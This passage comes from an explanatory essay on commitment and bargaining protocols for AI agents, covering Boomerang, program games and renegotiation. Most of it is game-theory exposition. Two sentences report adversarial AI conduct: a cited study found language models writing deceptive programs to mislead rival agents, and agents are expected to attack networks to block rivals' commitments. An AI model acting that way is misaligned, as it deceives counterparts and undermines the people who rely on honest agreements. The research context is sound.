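The seal removes the first mover's advantage only if Alice also keeps her move secret until Bob commits. If she has committed to going straight, she can prove it by sending him her move and nonce, and he should swerve if he hasn't committed yet. The agents would then race to commit first within the commit phase.

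### Boomerang

A proposed protocol called Boomerang lets agents see who committed first, but gives them time to undo a clash. It runs on a system that records when each commitment appeared, such as a blockchain, and has four rules:

1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period after publication and only then becomes binding. Nobody can shorten the period, because agents would then race to end it.
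2. Before the period ends, the owner decides whether to keep or withdraw the commitment and posts a hash of that decision with a nonce. It opens the hash after the period ends. If the opening doesn't match, the system rejects the commitment. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. A decision may depend on the final decision about another commitment only if the other one becomes binding earlier.
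4. The owner of a later commitment may let the owner of an earlier one make its decision depend on the later one. The earlier owner can decline.

In the protocol's own example, the drivers have three minutes before they meet, and commitments stay tentative for one minute.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice publishes "I dare", which becomes binding at 1:01 |
| 0:02 | Bob, who hasn't seen her commitment yet, publishes "I dare", which becomes binding at 1:02 |
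| 0:53 | Bob posts the hash of "if Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine" |
| 0:55 | Alice posts the hash of "I keep mine" |
| 1:04 | Bob opens his decision |
| 1:07 | Alice opens hers, so her commitment stands and Bob's lapses |

Alice gets 10 and Bob gets −20, as when they moved in turn. If their first commitments had been final, both would have crashed.

Bob could also have kept his commitment no matter what, but this wouldn't scare Alice into withdrawing, because she can't see his decision before hers is final. The conditional decision is at least as good for him whatever she does. If she keeps her commitment, he gets −20 instead of −100, and if she withdraws, he gets 10 either way. Alice can work this out, so she keeps her commitment.

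The right to cancel protects this order. Without it, Bob could seal "I keep mine" at 0:20 and send Alice the opening. She would then have 41 seconds to choose between withdrawing and crashing. The second rule lets her use his opening to cancel his commitment, so he has a good reason not to send it.

The timing of the hash can also reveal information. If an agent posts its hash right after publishing, it hints that it won't withdraw, so agents might race to post early. The protocol's author suggests accepting hashes only after part of the tentative period has passed.

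The fourth rule lets the drivers improve on a hasty result. At 0:37 Bob notices that both could stop. In return for Alice withdrawing her dare, he offers to stop, publicly declare her the braver driver and pay her 1. He would get −1 instead of −20, and she would get 11 instead of 10. His new commitment becomes binding at 1:37, after hers, so he has to let her decision depend on it. At 0:55 she seals "if Bob keeps his new commitment, I withdraw mine". He keeps it, and both stop.

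Alice could also decline and hold out for more. Stopping saves Bob 20, so any payment between 0 and 20 would leave both better off, and they must bargain again, this time over how much he pays. If she rejects a late offer, he may have no time to make another. The author therefore suggests a deadline for offers and a short wait before anyone can reject one.

With Boomerang, the driver who loses the race to publish first finds out in time to withdraw. The winner still gets 10, so both drivers still hurry at the start.

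### The trusted proxy and other weak points

Bob can get around the second rule by using a proxy. He announces that he will keep his commitment whatever Alice does, then gives his signing key to the proxy, which adds a nonce, posts the hash in his name and keeps the nonce to itself. If the proxy has a reputation for doing what it promises, Alice believes the announcement. But she can't cancel Bob's commitment without the nonce, so she has to withdraw or crash.

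Alice could offer to buy the nonce from the proxy, so the arrangement holds only if the proxy values its reputation more than her bribe. Bob could avoid that risk by using hardware that certifies which program it is running and releases the nonce only after the deadline. But Alice can do the same, and then they race to announce a proxy first. The paper leaves this problem open.

The protocol also needs everyone to agree on when each commitment appeared. If Alice's records put her first and Bob's put him first, each expects the other to yield, and they crash. The stamping committees described earlier could settle the order. Their clocks may not be accurate enough to show which of two commitments made a second apart came first, but any order that everyone accepts prevents the crash, even if it is wrong.

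Whoever controls the order in which commitments are processed has a large advantage. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, describe how blockchain operators read waiting transactions and insert their own ahead of them. An operator that saw Alice commit to "I dare" could publish its own dare first. The researchers also expect agents to attack the network so that rivals' commitments don't arrive. In earlier experiments they cite, agents learned to propose binding contracts, and one agent sometimes took nearly all the gains.

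An agent can also commit outside the protocol. If Alice binds herself through an ordinary smart contract that has no tentative period, waiting for her to reconsider won't help Bob. One proposed remedy is for participants to penalise outside commitments, but punishing also burdens the punisher, and each participant would rather leave it to the others. Agents that already have an advantage would also have little reason to adopt the protocol.

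An agent that expects to play many games of Chicken may dare even when it moves second, accepting a few crashes to earn a reputation for ruthlessness. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this, but would also erase good reputations. Erasing only the identities of ruthless agents doesn't work well either, because a new identity would then be a sign of ruthlessness.

### Programs that read each other

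In the protocols so far, agents seal a move. They can also seal a program that reads the other agent's program and then chooses the move. Game theorists call this a program game, or an open-source game. The program is meant to react to the other agent's program, but each agent has to choose its own program without seeing the other's.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. With ordinary sealed moves, both defect. But if both submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect", both cooperate, and a player who switches to a program that always defects gets 1 instead of 2.

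Commit-and-reveal suits this game because agents can seal programs the same way they seal bids. Once the programs are revealed, anyone can run them against each other to see the moves. As with bids, an agent might refuse to reveal its program, so the protocol needs either a deposit or a seal that can be opened without the owner's help.

If Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own, the race to commit first would return. Alice would submit "always dare", and Bob's best response would be a program that swerves against it.

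Comparing programs by their text is fragile, because one extra space makes two programs count as different. A program called FairBot instead looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives proofs, checked by the Lean proof assistant, of what happens when any two programs from a library of eight meet. A language-model agent produced some of the proofs. But a real rival may submit a program that isn't in any library. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs, which would lose the certainty of a proof.

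Language models can also write the programs, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found that they produced cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive ones. An agent that relies on a model to read its rival's program therefore has to expect programs written to mislead it.

Even agents that read each other's programs perfectly can clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting for Alice and Bob. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, slot 2 is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

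Suppose each agent chooses between two programs. The stubborn one always picks its owner's favourite slot. The flexible one accepts the other owner's favourite if the other program is stubborn, and otherwise picks its own owner's favourite. Let q be the probability that Bob's program is flexible. Alice's stubborn program earns 3 when his is flexible and 0 when it is stubborn, so it earns 3q on average. Her flexible program earns 1 when his is stubborn and 0 when it is flexible, because the two programs then pick different slots, so it earns 1 − q on average. The stubborn program is therefore better if q is above 1/4. If each agent believes the other is flexible with probability above 1/4, both submit the stubborn program and the meeting never happens.

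### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that keep their original demands but repair the damage if the demands clash. A renegotiation program works in three steps:

1. It checks that the other program also renegotiates.
2. It works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both programs would replace that result with the same better one, it plays its part in the better result. Otherwise it plays its default.

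In the meeting example, both programs could replace any clash with slot 3, which gives each owner 1 instead of 0.

An agent might fear that being willing to renegotiate weakens its position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that it doesn't, provided that the agent is sure others won't punish it for offering. That is, any program that doesn't end up renegotiating with the agent's program must treat it exactly as it would have treated the agent's default program. This assumption is plausible because others gain nothing by punishing the offer.

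Agents may prefer different improvements, so the full version lets each agent's program name a set of acceptable results and picks an efficient one from the overlap. A result is efficient if no other would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. The main theorem guarantees each agent at least its lowest payoff among the efficient results. In effect, a clash leaves an agent no worse off than giving in completely.

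The floor in chicken is −20, the payoff of the driver who swerves while the other dares. Renegotiation can therefore turn a crash into a game in which both swerve. If the drivers still dare with probability 3/11, each gains 80 in the 7.4% of games that would have been crashes, and each driver's average payoff rises from −20 to about −14. But once a crash is no worse than swerving, neither has a reason to swerve. If both always dare, each gets −20, so the guarantee still holds but the drivers are no better off than they were without it.

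*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a plainer account of the result, mentions unpublished work on this kind of problem in games where agents take turns. In that work, an agent keeps the default program it would have used if nobody were willing to renegotiate, and renegotiates only with agents that do the same.

The theorem cannot guarantee an agent more than its floor. If Alice believes that Bob will probably accept her favourite result as the replacement for a clash, she has no reason to accept anything that gives him more than his floor.

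The result assumes that agents choose their programs independently. Each must believe that its own choice is almost no evidence of the other's, or must ignore any such evidence. The result also assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs and can trust the code they read. Sealing the programs supports independence, because no agent can react to the other's choice. But two agents that run on the same language model may choose alike even if they learn nothing about each other. An agent that knows this may treat its own choice as evidence of the other's, and then the proof doesn't apply. The plainer account lists this case, and the case where one agent moves first, as open questions.

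### Choosing not to look

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), DiGiovanni drops the assumption that agents choose their programs at the same time. Before bargaining starts, an agent can commit to part of its program, such as never accepting less than half, and decide the rest later. It can also spend time thinking or developing better ways to commit, and it can open or close an information channel, such as a trusted server that would tell it what the other agent has committed to. Bargaining starts when each agent knows which program the other has chosen.

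An agent may protect itself by closing the channel through which it learns of others' commitments. Suppose Alice wants to commit to a sophisticated program but can't yet do so credibly. Bob could use the delay to commit to a high demand, but he benefits only if she learns of it and gives in. If he knows that her channel is closed, he has less reason to try. However, he may close his channel too, and they may then commit to incompatible programs.

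DiGiovanni's follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains why Bob might refuse to look even when looking would prevent a clash. If Alice's program can tell whether he looked, she has a reason to make it demand more when he did, because an agent that looks first probably plans to adapt. Suppose her program demands 80 of 100 if he looked and 50 if he didn't. Bob gets 20 by looking. If he commits to 50 without looking, he gets 50 if her program accepts and nothing otherwise, so not looking is better on average if he thinks it will accept more than 40% of the time.

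Bob has the same difficulty if he doesn't look but submits a program that lowers its demand after a clash, because Alice's program can detect this and ask for more. Renegotiation programs avoid this by changing a result only if the other program makes the same demands against them as it would against their defaults. If Alice's program asks for more because Bob's can renegotiate, the result doesn't change.

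DiGiovanni concludes that researchers shouldn't assume AI bargainers will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is the best reply to the others. Agents may have good reasons to avoid the information that would let them find one. He adds that past behaviour may be a poor guide to a new negotiation with higher stakes, and that rational agents can differ in how they reason about each other. The 3/11 in the chicken example is therefore a benchmark, and two agents with mistaken beliefs about each other could crash much more often or not at all.

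If Bob can read Alice's program on a server, he can't easily prove that he didn't. But if both programs stay encrypted until a set drand round, everyone knows that neither agent could have looked, and Alice gains nothing from a clause that punishes looking. Sealing doesn't hide what an agent has already revealed, however. If Alice proved her demand to Bob last week, he can still react to it even if she seals it today.

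### Showing private information only to the right program

Private information, which DiGiovanni's model leaves out, can cause bargaining to break down even when neither side is stubborn. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adapts an example about war. Country 1 offers to split a territory with country 2, which can accept or fight. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak.

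Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.2 from fighting, whoever wins, and country 2 wins 70% of wars if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to a strong country 2 and 0.1 to a weak one. Both types would accept an offer of 0.5, which leaves country 1 with 0.5. Only a weak country 2 would accept an offer of 0.1, which leaves country 1 with 0.9. A strong one would fight, and war is worth only 0.1 to country 1. The low offer is better if country 1 thinks country 2 is more likely weak than strong. If country 2 turns out to be strong, the two fight and lose 0.4 between them.

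Country 2 could avoid the war by letting inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 knows that the weak point is in one of two places. It won't guess which, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. An inspection would reveal the location, so a strong country 2 may prefer war to inspection.

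DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side submit a device, which may be a program, that controls that side's actions and what it reveals. Country 2's device reveals country 2's strength and weak point only if country 1's device has already committed to a peaceful split and no attack. If the agreed split gives a strong country 2 a share of 0.6, country 2's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and country 1's rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

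They prove that such devices can support any achievable division that gives each side at least what it could secure if the others punished it for deviating. If one player submits a different device, the others punish that player and share their information while hiding it from that player. The devices must not get stuck with each waiting for the other to reveal first. In the basic construction, each device avoids this by checking which device the other side submitted, without waiting to see what it does. The proof again has everyone submit simultaneously and independently.

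When two agents negotiate a price, their private information might be a budget or a deadline. Alice's program could disclose her budget only to a program that has committed to splitting the gains equally. Disclosures have to be verifiable, because otherwise Bob's program could lie about his own information in return. If someone has already certified the figure being disclosed, a zero-knowledge proof might reveal only the part that the deal depends on, without exposing details that would weaken that party's bargaining position.
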